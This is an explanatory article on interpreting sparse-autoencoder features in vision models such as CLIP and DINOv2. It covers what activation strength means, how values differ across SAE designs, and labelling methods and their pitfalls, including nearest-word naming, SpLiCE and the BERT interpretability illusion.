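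Confidence and prominence are hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs. For example, a small dog half hidden by fog is both less prominent and harder to recognise. Comparing a sharp picture of a distant dog with a close-up of a blurred shape that might be a dog would separate them. The close-up should produce a higher activation if the activation tracks prominence, and the distant dog should if it tracks confidence.

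With a patch-level SAE, an image's activation also depends on how researchers combine the activations of its patches. Taking the maximum discards information about how much of the image an object covers. Suppose a dog feature has an activation of 4 on every patch that shows the dog, and zero elsewhere. If the dog covers 98 of 196 patches, the maximum is 4 and the average is 2. If it covers only 10, the maximum is still 4, but the average falls to about 0.2.

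### Activation mass and importance

Daujotas used these observations to justify activation mass, the sum of the activations in a group of features, as a measure of the group's importance. The sum is at least as large as the length of the group's contribution to the reconstruction, and equal to it only when the features all have the same direction. For example, if the directions for "dog" and "snow" are perpendicular, activations of 3 and 4 have a mass of 7 but produce a vector of length 5.

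The gap can be very large when there are many features. If 6,458 features each had an activation of 0.01, their mass would be about 65. Their combined contribution would also have a length of about 65 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 0.8 if their directions were random. Daujotas grouped features with similar directions, which keeps the gap small. Summing activations across unrelated features would be much less meaningful.

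Using mass to measure importance also assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to its activation, but a model's output may not change in proportion. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, then increased the activations of individual features. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" shifted the predictions towards male, and increasing "blonde" shifted them towards female. These effects levelled off at higher activations, where further increases added mass but hardly changed the prediction.

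The strongest feature may not be the one that matters for a task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes "feature occlusion" in a language model, where slightly stronger concepts overshadow one that is causally relevant to the task. Finding out which feature drove a decision requires changing the features and observing the output.

### Why values from different SAEs are not comparable

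An activation of 5 in one SAE can represent the same content as an activation of 3 in another, partly because of how each SAE was trained. An L1 penalty lowers a feature's activation by $\lambda/2$ when no other feature is active. With $\lambda = 0.5$, true activations of 5 and 0.5 become 4.75 and 0.25, so the strong feature appears 19 times as strong as the weak one instead of 10 times.

Dividing by the maximum does not correct this shrinkage. Suppose a watermark's true activation is 0.3 and its true maximum is 0.5, so the activation is 60% of the maximum. If shrinkage subtracts 0.25 from both, they become 0.05 and 0.25, and the activation is only 20% of the maximum. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that L1 training can miss subtle but important concepts, and a faint watermark may well be one.

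Even the same $\lambda$ can have different effects. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 8,192 features for vectors of 768 numbers, and its penalty is the average of the activations instead of their sum. The reconstruction error is an average too. For a single feature, the loss is then

$$\frac{(a - z)^2}{768} + \frac{\lambda z}{8192}$$

which is smallest at $z = a - 0.047\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 lowers the activation by about 0.02 here, compared with 0.25 when the loss uses sums.

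TopK avoids this shrinkage, but whether a feature appears depends on what else is in the picture. Suppose the dog photograph also contained a person and a car, whose features had activations of 2 and 1. With K = 3, the SAE would keep "dog in snow", the person and the car, and set the watermark to zero. A zero in a TopK code can therefore mean that other features were stronger. For a very plain picture, the SAE can instead fill its remaining places with weak features that a penalty would have removed.

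A strict limit on the number of active features can also raise the highest activations by merging concepts. For example, a "dog" feature at 3 and a "snow" feature at 4 can become one "dog in snow" feature at 5, although the picture contains no more dog or snow. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that stricter sparsity creates such composite features in practice, because the distribution of TopK activation values changed shape as K increased. Among features with activations above 15, a smaller share had valid names in the TopK SAE than in their Matryoshka SAE. This evidence is indirect, since a feature without a valid name can also represent a single concept missing from the vocabulary.

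An activation's strength also depends on how the data was prepared. For its SAEs, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) subtracted the average vector and then rescaled every patch vector to length 1. The same preparation would change the watermark's 0.5 to about 0.1 in the dog photograph, but to 1 in a picture with nothing but the same watermark. After rescaling, an activation measures a concept's strength relative to everything else in the vector.

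### Do weak activations mean the same as strong ones?

A feature's label usually describes the images that activate it most strongly, and these are often the only images a gallery shows. The label would also fit images with weaker activations if those activations meant that the same concept was present to a lesser degree.

Researchers first studied this question for SAEs on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined features of a small transformer across intervals of activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, rated how specifically features of Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the concepts they were thought to represent. A commenter on Daujotas's first post used "monosemantic" to describe features with the same meaning at all activations. For vectors of 512 numbers, the commenter's own language-model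 SAEs gave the best results with an average of 20 to 100 active features, judging by samples of 30 features.

For vision models, the most detailed studies concern neurons. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, worked with the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and with photographs in which annotators had outlined every object. For each neuron they did the following:

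1. Collect its non-zero activations at all positions in all the pictures.
2. Sort them into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, with k-means.
3. For each range, search for a formula of three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", whose outlined areas best match the places where the neuron's activation falls in that range.

They ran the same search on an untrained network, where activations have no learned meaning, and the resulting formulas were mostly unions of colours. They called a range of a trained neuron unspecialised if it had this kind of formula. Among 128 randomly chosen neurons, the weakest range was unspecialised in 93% of cases and the next in 37%. The figure was 1% for the middle range and zero for the two strongest.

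The matching score alone would be misleading here. It is the area where the formula and the activations overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The weakest range scored 0.27 and the strongest 0.09, even though the weakest was the least informative. Colours cover large parts of almost every picture, so they overlap easily with the activations.

The middle ranges were often meaningful. In many neurons, lower activations corresponded to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones to specific objects. The lower activations tended to surround the object that produced the higher ones. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so someone who looked at only one range would have given it a misleading label.

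Mu and Andreas had earlier judged 31% of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of all activation ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic, though they stress that this judgement is subjective. It is also unclear how they treated the colour formulas. If they had counted these as unrelated concepts, at most about 7% of neurons could have passed as consistent, but about 15% did.

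Weak activations can still affect what a network does. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a later account of the same method, reports that blocking activations in the lower ranges changed predictions about as much as blocking the highest ones. It describes the unspecialised activations as less important than the rest.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how a neuron's effect is spread over images. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for every image in ImageNet's validation set. Then they added up the changes, starting with the images on which the neuron was most active:

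| Images, from strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% mattered about eight times as much as an average image, but there were so few of them that almost all of the effect came from other images. These figures don't carry over directly to SAE features, which are zero on most images. If a feature is active on 1% of images, the top 0.2% are a fifth of the images that activate it, and the strongest ones probably account for a much larger share of its effect.

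Neuron 136 in Oikarinen and Weng's paper closely resembles the worked example. At high activations it responded to snow and skiing, and its explanation begins with snowmobiles, skis and sleds. At lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. Sled dogs might connect the two responses, but Oikarinen and Weng treat these as distinct roles. Methods that explain only the top activations missed the dogs. Neuron 140 was more consistent, responding to different types of birds in different activation ranges.

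The evidence for vision SAEs is less direct. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute low activations to reconstruction rather than meaning, but they take this claim from Templeton and colleagues' work on language models and do not test it on images. Some of their results suggest that weak activations carry information. When they rebuilt CLIP embeddings from the strongest activations and then added weaker ones, the reconstruction kept improving with ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A measure of whether similar images stay close together followed a similar pattern, which would be surprising if the weaker activations were pure noise. But features can preserve similarity without representing anything a person could name.

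### Treating features as on or off

One response to these difficulties is to ignore the strength and record only whether a feature is active. Klotz and colleagues do this when they match features to human annotations, counting a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. They argue that if a feature's strength encodes several concepts, the feature has not separated them and should score badly.

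Suppose a feature fires strongly on 40 pictures of snow and weakly on 60 pictures of dogs. If we ignore strength, only 40% of its active images show snow, so it is a poor match for "snow". Setting a threshold above the dog activations could make it a perfect match. Klotz and colleagues want the low score because they are measuring whether a feature stands for one concept. Someone who only needs a snow detector would prefer to use the threshold.

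The researchers also tried a matching method that uses the activation values. On everyday scenes with labelled objects, it was competitive with their main method for small and medium dictionaries. On bird photographs with detailed attributes, it did hardly better on a trained SAE than on an untrained one. The features it chose also responded less reliably when they changed the concept in the picture. These results favour ignoring strength for this task, but the annotations record only whether an attribute is present, so a feature could not score higher for tracking how thick the fog is or how large the dog is.

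Ignoring strength also gives the weakest activations as much weight as the strongest. This does less harm in Klotz and colleagues' SAEs, because most of them keep only about 32 features per image, which already removes many weak activations. But one image activated 6,458 of Fry's features, and each would count as much as the feature for the image's main subject.

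## How does a feature get its label?

An SAE only numbers its features, so labels must be assigned separately. For feature 3552 in one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' dictionaries, a program compared the feature's direction with the CLIP embeddings of many words and labeled it "smile", the closest match. The images and captions that activated the feature most strongly did involve smiling.

People can also label a feature by looking at its top-activating images, or a multimodal model (a language model that accepts pictures as well as text) can label it from the same images. Another approach builds the dictionary out of words, so its features don't need to be named.

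### Summaries by people

A person labels a feature with a word or phrase for what most of its top-activating images share and ordinary images lack. SAE features in language models often have a direct link to words. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that vision features lack this link, so human annotation is still the standard way to give them meaning.

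People can recognise themes that no single word expresses, such as "repeated identical animals or people", one of Fry's labels. Fry worried that a feature might respond to something other than what its label described, which its top images also happened to share. So for a few features he generated pictures designed to activate the feature strongly. The picture for his "tennis" feature contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", which stand for the Association of Tennis Professionals. Such pictures are useful evidence because they don't depend on which photographs are in the dataset. But Fry found that the technique was too sensitive to its settings, and required too much computation, to use on a whole dictionary.

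The typical error is to settle on a theme and explain away the images that don't fit. The top images for Fry's "Italy" feature included some ambulances, and those for "Harry Potter" included some bridges. He called both a by-product of ImageNet, which is plausible because ImageNet has no class for Italy or Harry Potter, so its closest images may be a poor match. But a feature that responded to both Italy and ambulances would have the same top images.

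The other problem is time. Daujotas's first SAE had about 58,000 features that were active on at least one image. At two minutes each, labelling them would take one person more than 1,900 hours.

### Labels written by a multimodal model

Daujotas gave the job to Google's Gemini. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* describes the procedure:

1. Collect some of the feature's top-activating images.
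2. Add the feature at high strength to a standard picture. Daujotas calls the resulting picture the feature's icon.
3. Give Gemini the top images, the standard picture and the icon, and ask for a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

The icon is included because top images have many things in common by accident. Photographs of American robins also tend to contain branches, lawns and blurred backgrounds, but if the icon differs from the standard picture only by a robin, the branches are probably incidental. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly showed the change. For the rest, Gemini had to rely almost entirely on the top images.

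A reviewer then rated 200 randomly chosen labels and found 63% of them good or great. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be between about 56% and 70%. If 63% holds for all of the roughly 50,000 features in the public library, about 18,500 labels are less than good.

The rating is also a fairly lenient test. It comes from one person, and the post gives no criteria for a good label. Accepting a reasonable label after reading it is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Daujotas planned to add a stricter check, in which a model uses the label to predict which images fit it.

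He also planned to show the labelling model several features with similar directions and ask it to tell them apart. Labels written one at a time often fail to distinguish similar features. If five features all respond to cats, a model that sees each feature's images separately can correctly label all five "cats" without telling the reader how they differ.

A user of the library found a more serious problem with one feature, which seemed to represent casual photos of trans women in nice dresses. Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes". This label is a judgement about the photos and omits what they show. Someone who saw it at the top of an image's list of features would expect offensive material, and a filter that blocked the feature would remove ordinary pictures of trans women. Daujotas agreed with the criticism.

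This is one case, so we can't tell how common such labels are. A person describing the same pictures would be less likely to make this error, which probably reflects how Gemini's developers trained it to treat sensitive subjects. The user suggested trying Anthropic's Claude instead. Daujotas had not seen a large difference between providers, but this was a general impression, not a test of sensitive features.

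### The nearest word

If an SAE decomposes CLIP's final output, a program can look for the word whose text embedding is closest to each feature's direction. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, introduced this method. They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and took the 20,000 most frequent English words as their vocabulary. With $d_k$ for the direction of feature $k$ and $T(v)$ for CLIP's embedding of the word $v$, the rule is

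$$\text{label}_k = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_k,\, T(v)\big)$$

The decoder produces the direction $d_k$ when only feature $k$ is active. The rule in effect finds the best one-word caption for an image containing only this feature. Cosine similarity suits this task because CLIP's training used the same measure to match images with captions.

The method needs no images or human labour, but it always returns a word, even when no word in the vocabulary fits. The "dog in snow" feature from the worked example has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the vocabulary contains only "dog" at (1, 0, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1, 0), the similarity is 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for "snow", so the feature gets the label "snow". The photograph of a dog in snow would then have "snow" at the top of its list, and "dog" would not appear in the list.

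Rao and colleagues observed this kind of error when they changed the vocabulary. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct, more specific name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge, so these names are understandable, but a reader would think the model had recognised a city.

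In Rao and colleagues' scene classifier, one of the features that contributed most to the prediction "junkyard" was named "toaster", although it had responded to corroded surfaces. They count this as an intuitive explanation based on similar appearance. It is intuitive once you have seen the picture, but someone who saw only the label would think the feature had responded to a toaster.

#### How often the nearest word is right

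To test the names, Rao and colleagues sampled features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned words. Participants saw each feature's top images from three datasets and rated how consistent the images were and, if they had a common theme, how accurately the name described it. They also rated individual entries of the CLIP embedding, which had names from an older method. Participants generally rated the SAE features as more consistent and better named.

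Features less similar to their assigned word had less consistent images, and the low-similarity group did poorly. A low similarity score is therefore a useful warning sign, even though the score uses no images. Some features had consistent images but an inaccurate name, which Rao and colleagues attribute partly to a vocabulary of single words.

Rao and colleagues also compared the names with existing annotations, using the labelled attributes of a scene dataset, SUN Attributes, as the vocabulary. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. After they dropped features with a low similarity to their word, the named features scored 18.3 out of 100. This was somewhat worse than using CLIP directly, without an SAE, to retrieve images for each attribute, which scored 22.0. However, they had not trained the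 SAE on these scenes.

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) replicated the core ideas, but its results were weaker. Many of the active features did not appear to match their assigned names. The two studies are compatible if the features that match a word well are not the ones active on most images. Byrman and colleagues also changed how features are matched with words. Participants in their user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable, but the classifier built on the features became slightly less accurate.

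#### Rejecting weak matches

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same method with three extra tests. A feature receives a name only if it passes all of them:

- The cosine similarity between the feature and the word is above 0.42.
- The best word is more than twice as similar to the feature as the second-best word.
- The feature keeps only one word, the most similar.

They also checked the top words for each feature by hand, and very few features passed. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 6,144 features. For Matryoshka SAEs, "reverse weighting" puts more emphasis on the sparse levels during training, and "uniform weighting" treats all levels equally.

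| SAE | One word, similarity above 0.42 | All three tests | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strongest penalty | 874 | 97 | 1.6% |
| ReLU, weakest penalty | 77 | 8 | 0.1% |
| TopK, K = 64 | 873 | 238 | 3.9% |
| TopK, K = 256 | 168 | 134 | 2.2% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 237 | 140 | 2.3% |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 195 | 125 | 2.0% |

The paper's headline figure of over 120 concepts therefore amounts to about one feature in fifty. Larger dictionaries did not produce more named features. With reverse weighting, the number fell from 140 to 121 when the dictionary grew to 24,576 features, so only 0.5% of them were named.

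(The paper also mentions shares of about 10% for TopK and 1–3% for the other designs. It calculates these from 37,445 "neurons", which cannot be the size of a dictionary with 6,144 features. They match the counts of similarities above 0.42 before the one-word rule, so 37,445 is probably the number of words in the vocabulary.)

The smaller reverse-weighted SAE averaged about 1,050 active features per ImageNet image. If named features are active as often as the others, someone reading the list for a single image would find accepted names for only about 24 of them.

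A feature without an accepted name can still be interpretable. The vocabulary contains near-synonyms such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue that matched "blue" at 0.50 and "bleu" at 0.40 would fail the second test, because 0.50 is not twice 0.40. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that such overlaps, along with the many words that have no visual meaning, prevent definite conclusions about how many concepts the SAEs learned. The strict tests replace some bad names with no name, which is also an error. The "dog in snow" feature above, badly named "snow", would pass the 0.42 threshold but end up unnamed because it would fail the second test, since 0.8 is only 1.33 times 0.6.

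The threshold of 0.42 also applies only to this setup. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's average vector, $b_{\text{pre}}$, from the word embeddings before comparing them with the features, even the best similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, so a threshold of 0.42 would have rejected nearly everything. Without the subtraction, similarities for correct names rose above 0.42. More than 95% of the words had the same best feature either way, but the researchers chose to skip the subtraction because a manual check suggested that the lower scores understated how good the matches were.

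#### Where the method stops working

Comparing features with words requires both to be in the same space. Fry's SAE worked on a layer inside CLIP, before the final projection. He tried to explain its features using CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet class names, and reported that this "did not work at all". He also tried the decoder's feature directions, with and without correcting for the SAE's bias, but neither version gave good explanations.

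Fry spent less than a day on this, so his poor result is weak evidence that the approach can't work. One likely cause is that the remaining layers transform the vector before CLIP compares it with text. Another is that ImageNet has no class names for the features he liked best, such as "Italy" and "taxidermy", so even a perfect comparison would have given them the wrong label. DINOv2 has no text encoder to compare with.

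Even in the shared space, images and texts tend to activate different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text embeddings from CLIP and three other vision-language models. They gave each feature a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. The score ranges from 0, when only texts activate the feature, to 1, when only images do. Nearly all the features that contributed most to the reconstructions scored close to 0 or 1.

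Many of these features nevertheless had directions that barely distinguished images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the rule that keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input. For example, a "dog" feature might need a score of 5 to be kept. If pictures of dogs score up to 5.5 and sentences about dogs up to 4.8, the feature is active only on pictures, even though the scores are similar.

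Naming a feature by its direction can still work when most features respond mainly to images or mainly to text, because this method ignores whether the word activates the feature. Running the word "dog" through the SAE would mostly activate text features, so it would be a poor way to label image features. Papadimitriou and colleagues link image features to text features by looking for pairs that are active on matching pictures and captions and have similar directions. The captions that activate the text feature could then suggest a label for the image feature.

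The "smile" feature is an exception, since both pictures and captions activated it. Zaigrajew and colleagues had subtracted separate averages from image and text embeddings, which removes much of the difference between them and may explain this.

### A dictionary made of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* chooses the words first and uses their CLIP embeddings as the dictionary, so no feature needs a label afterwards. It then calculates how much each word contributes to an image's embedding.

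The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection of images with text. It contains the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after filtering. The filtering ensures that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and it removes any phrase whose embedding is almost the same as the average of its two words' embeddings.

For an image with embedding $z$, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that solve

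$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where each column of $C$ is the embedding of one word or phrase. The two terms are the same as in the original SAE loss, but the dictionary never changes, and there is no encoder. A standard algorithm solves the problem from scratch for every image. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3, most images get between 5 and 20 words.

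The weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't represent opposites as opposite directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 between a word and its antonym, and 0.87 between a word and the same word preceded by "not". Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly but made the words agree less well with human-written captions.

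#### Closing the gap between images and texts

CLIP trains images and captions to match, but their embeddings occupy separate regions. Two random images had an average similarity of about 0.3, as did two random texts, while an image and a text had an average of about zero. Each kind of embedding forms a narrow cone around its own average direction. Adding up word vectors with positive weights always gives a vector inside the text cone, so it can't reach an image. SpLiCE corrects for this as follows:

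1. Subtract the average image embedding from the image, and rescale the result to length 1.
2. Subtract the average word embedding from every word, and rescale those to length 1 too.
3. Solve for the weights.
4. To get back to a CLIP embedding, rescale the weighted sum, add the average image embedding and rescale again.

After the subtraction, all three average similarities were zero. The researchers also decomposed the average image to see whether subtracting it would discard anything important. The resulting words were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly describe web photographs in general.

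#### Do CLIP embeddings add up?

SpLiCE depends on the linear representation hypothesis. To test it, the researchers placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. They embedded the two originals and the combined picture, and looked for the weights that best solved

$$w_a z_a + w_b z_b = z_{ab}$$

For ImageNet pictures, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real embedding was 0.76. For pairs of joined captions, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47, and the similarity was 0.88. The SpLiCE paper concludes that a combined embedding is roughly the average of its parts.

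The weights fit that description, but the similarity for images is not very high. A cosine of 0.76 means that the two originals account for about 58% of the squared length of the combined embedding. That is still far better than chance, since two unrelated photographs, with similarities of 0.3 to the target and to each other, would give a cosine of only about 0.37. The test also covers only whole pictures side by side, so it doesn't show whether "yellow" and "car" add up to the embedding of a yellow car.

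#### Evidence that the words fit

In the paper's user study, participants saw 20 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly. Each picture came with the six most important concepts according to two methods, and participants rated these from 1 to 5. They found SpLiCE's words significantly more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two competing methods. Leaving out misclassified pictures probably helped all the methods, since one would most expect strange words when the model is wrong. People can also judge whether a word suits a picture without knowing whether CLIP's embedding contains that concept.

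A comparison with known facts is more convincing, though it covers only two concepts. The researchers decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and averaged the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" for each model year. The averages generally followed the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars in the dataset.

### Why a word can still mislead

With SpLiCE, nobody has to guess a feature's name, but readers still have to interpret the word used as its label. CLIP's text encoder learned its vector for "doll" from captions containing that word, and what it learned may differ from what a reader understands by it. For example, "doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the pictures showed real people. The SpLiCE paper attributes this to a bias in CLIP or in the way its training captions describe people in kimonos.

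Words can also have several meanings. For pictures of face powder, the fifth most common concept was "benefit", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Benefit is a cosmetics brand. Some words come from writing in the picture rather than from an object. For example, one photograph of a sign produced the words on the sign.

The regression can also only use words in its vocabulary. It represents ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". These words describe the breed's coat, shape and colour well, but someone who saw only the list might imagine three dogs, or a poodle crossed with a retriever. Other species, such as the red-breasted merganser, are hard to describe in one or two words. Adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary made classification from the reconstructed embeddings considerably more accurate.

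A missing word is even harder to interpret. Most of the words SpLiCE selects are nouns, and the researchers suspect that nouns often imply adjectives. "Lemon", for instance, already implies "yellow" and "fruit", so the penalty on the weights makes SpLiCE less likely to list all three. A picture of a lemon may have no weight on "yellow", just as the photograph of a dog in snow had no activation for "dog".

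A word that looks odd may still describe the images, and the only way to find out is to look at them. "Lilac flowers" ranked high for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the monarch pictures in ImageNet's validation set contain purple flowers. "Doll" looked just as odd for the kimonos, but it didn't describe anything in those pictures.

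## How can labelling features by eye go wrong?

Even someone who looks at the images behind a label can misread them. Suppose the 16 top-activating images of a feature all share some property X, and a person labels the feature X. Someone else later finds the feature near the top of the list for a new photograph and concludes that the photograph contains X. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

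- Ordinary images in the dataset mostly lack X.
- Images that activate the feature less strongly also contain X.
- X itself activates the feature, rather than something that often appears alongside X.
- The feature behaves the same way on photographs from other sources.

A reader who also takes an inactive feature to mean that a photograph lacks X is assuming that every image with X activates the feature.

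The images that activate a feature most strongly can't alone establish that a label fits the rest. If a feature is active on 10,000 images, the top 16 are 0.16% of them. If 16 images drawn at random from the 10,000 all fit the label, one could be 95% confident that at least 83% of the 10,000 do. But the top 16 are selected for their high activation, so they support no such estimate for the other 9,984.

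### The strongest images are unusual images

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to describe neurons in vision networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% began to show concepts only slightly related to the description. Across this wider range, descriptions of colours and other simple properties fitted better than those of more complex concepts.

The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of suitable pictures. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so even if a neuron detected a single class perfectly, at least 90% of the top 1% of images that activate it most strongly would show something else. Most neurons also have a nonzero value on every image, which makes it hard to say which images belong to a neuron's concept. SAE features are easier to check because they are zero on most images. If a feature labelled "ambulance" is active on pictures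 without ambulances, the label is incomplete or the feature makes mistakes.

A feature's meaning sometimes changes at lower activations. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a gallery of its top images would not show the animals.

A gallery can also make a feature's boundary look sharper than it is. If a feature's top images all show thick fog and ordinary photographs show none, "fog" seems to separate the two groups cleanly. But the reader can't tell from either group whether the feature is also active on haze, smoke or an overexposed sky.

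Gu and colleagues tested how much top images reveal about such borderline cases. They randomly chose 1,000 patch-level features, excluding those active on more than 0.1% of images or with more than 20% of their activation on the background. For each feature, they found five pairs of photographs with very similar embeddings but very different activations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra then picked the photograph in each pair that it judged to activate the feature more. The table shows how often it was right for DINOv3 features with each kind of evidence. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

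| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description written from the top images | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images, with the active regions marked | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images with low activations | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so on birds and cars the top images took the model only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A description did worse than the images it summarised, so some information was lost in writing it. Adding images with low activations helped more than anything else in the table, probably because they show what the feature does not respond to.

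The pairs were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often a label fails on ordinary photographs. The judge was a model, and a bird expert might have done better.

### The dataset limits what can appear

A gallery contains only pictures from its dataset. Fry attributed the ambulances among the top images of his "Italy" feature to ImageNet. Ambulances are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 16 random pictures would contain 0.016 ambulances on average, and several in the top 16 can't be an accident. Either a large share of ImageNet's recognisably Italian pictures are ambulances, or the feature also responds to something about ambulances. Testing the feature on photographs of ambulances from many countries would settle the question, because a feature for Italy should be active mainly on the Italian ones.

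The dataset can also change the apparent meaning completely. In the earlier worked example, the activation of "dog in snow" was $\text{ReLU}(\tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{4}x_2 - 5)$, where $x_1$ is the amount of dog in the embedding and $x_2$ the amount of snow. This feature could get three different labels from three datasets:

| Dataset | Embedding of a top image | Activation | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
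| Dogs playing outside in winter | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | dog in snow |
| Pets indoors | (6, 0, 0) | 5 | dog |
| Mountain landscapes without animals | (0, 8, 0) | 5 | snow |

Each label fits its own gallery perfectly, and the activations are equal, so they give no hint that anything is wrong.

#### The illusion in BERT

The best-known real case comes from BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence by the final vector of its class token, much as a vision transformer represents an image. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most.

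Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset they describe, but never the same one:

- Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date.
- Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

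Other neurons behaved similarly, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

To check that they weren't imagining these patterns, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some the top sentences for a random direction in the embedding space, and some were random sentences. Two people judged each set:

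| Type of set | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since they appeared far more often there than in random sentences. But random directions produced them just as often as neurons did. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

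The random sentences also show how unreliable a single annotator is. In about a third of individual judgements of the random sets, the annotator saw a pattern. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others, with one recording an average of 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so the most extreme sentences along a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, sentences close together in the space tend to be similar, so those furthest along a direction are likely to share a theme. Third, the annotators tend to see patterns that aren't there.

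Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

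The study didn't cover images or SAE features. SAEs have one advantage here, because a sparse feature may be inactive on the whole of a new dataset, while a neuron always has ten top sentences. Comparing activation strengths can also help, but not always. In BERT, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped between datasets in 38% of comparisons. Sparsity doesn't remove the underlying problem either. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) point out in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that SAE features have implicit "domains of applicability", the regions of input or activation space where they are meaningful.

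### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or one category off

A demonstration of Daujotas's second SAE labelled the big cat in a photograph as a tiger, and a reader pointed out that it was a leopard. The reader noted that the cats in the pictures generated from the edited embeddings also looked like leopards. None had stripes, and they were either spotted, like most leopards, or entirely black, which is not unusual in leopards.

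In this case the embedding was more accurate than the person describing it. But each picture depended on the whole embedding, so the missing stripes don't prove that any single feature represents leopards. The spots could have come from a general "big cat" feature combined with one for spotted coats.

A person can also miss a theme for lack of knowledge. One of Fry's features was active on pictures of French things, including the national football team's kit and a Dassault Rafale fighter jet. He suggested readers use Google Lens, an image search tool, to confirm that everything pictured was French. Someone who recognised neither the kit nor the aircraft might have called the feature polysemantic.

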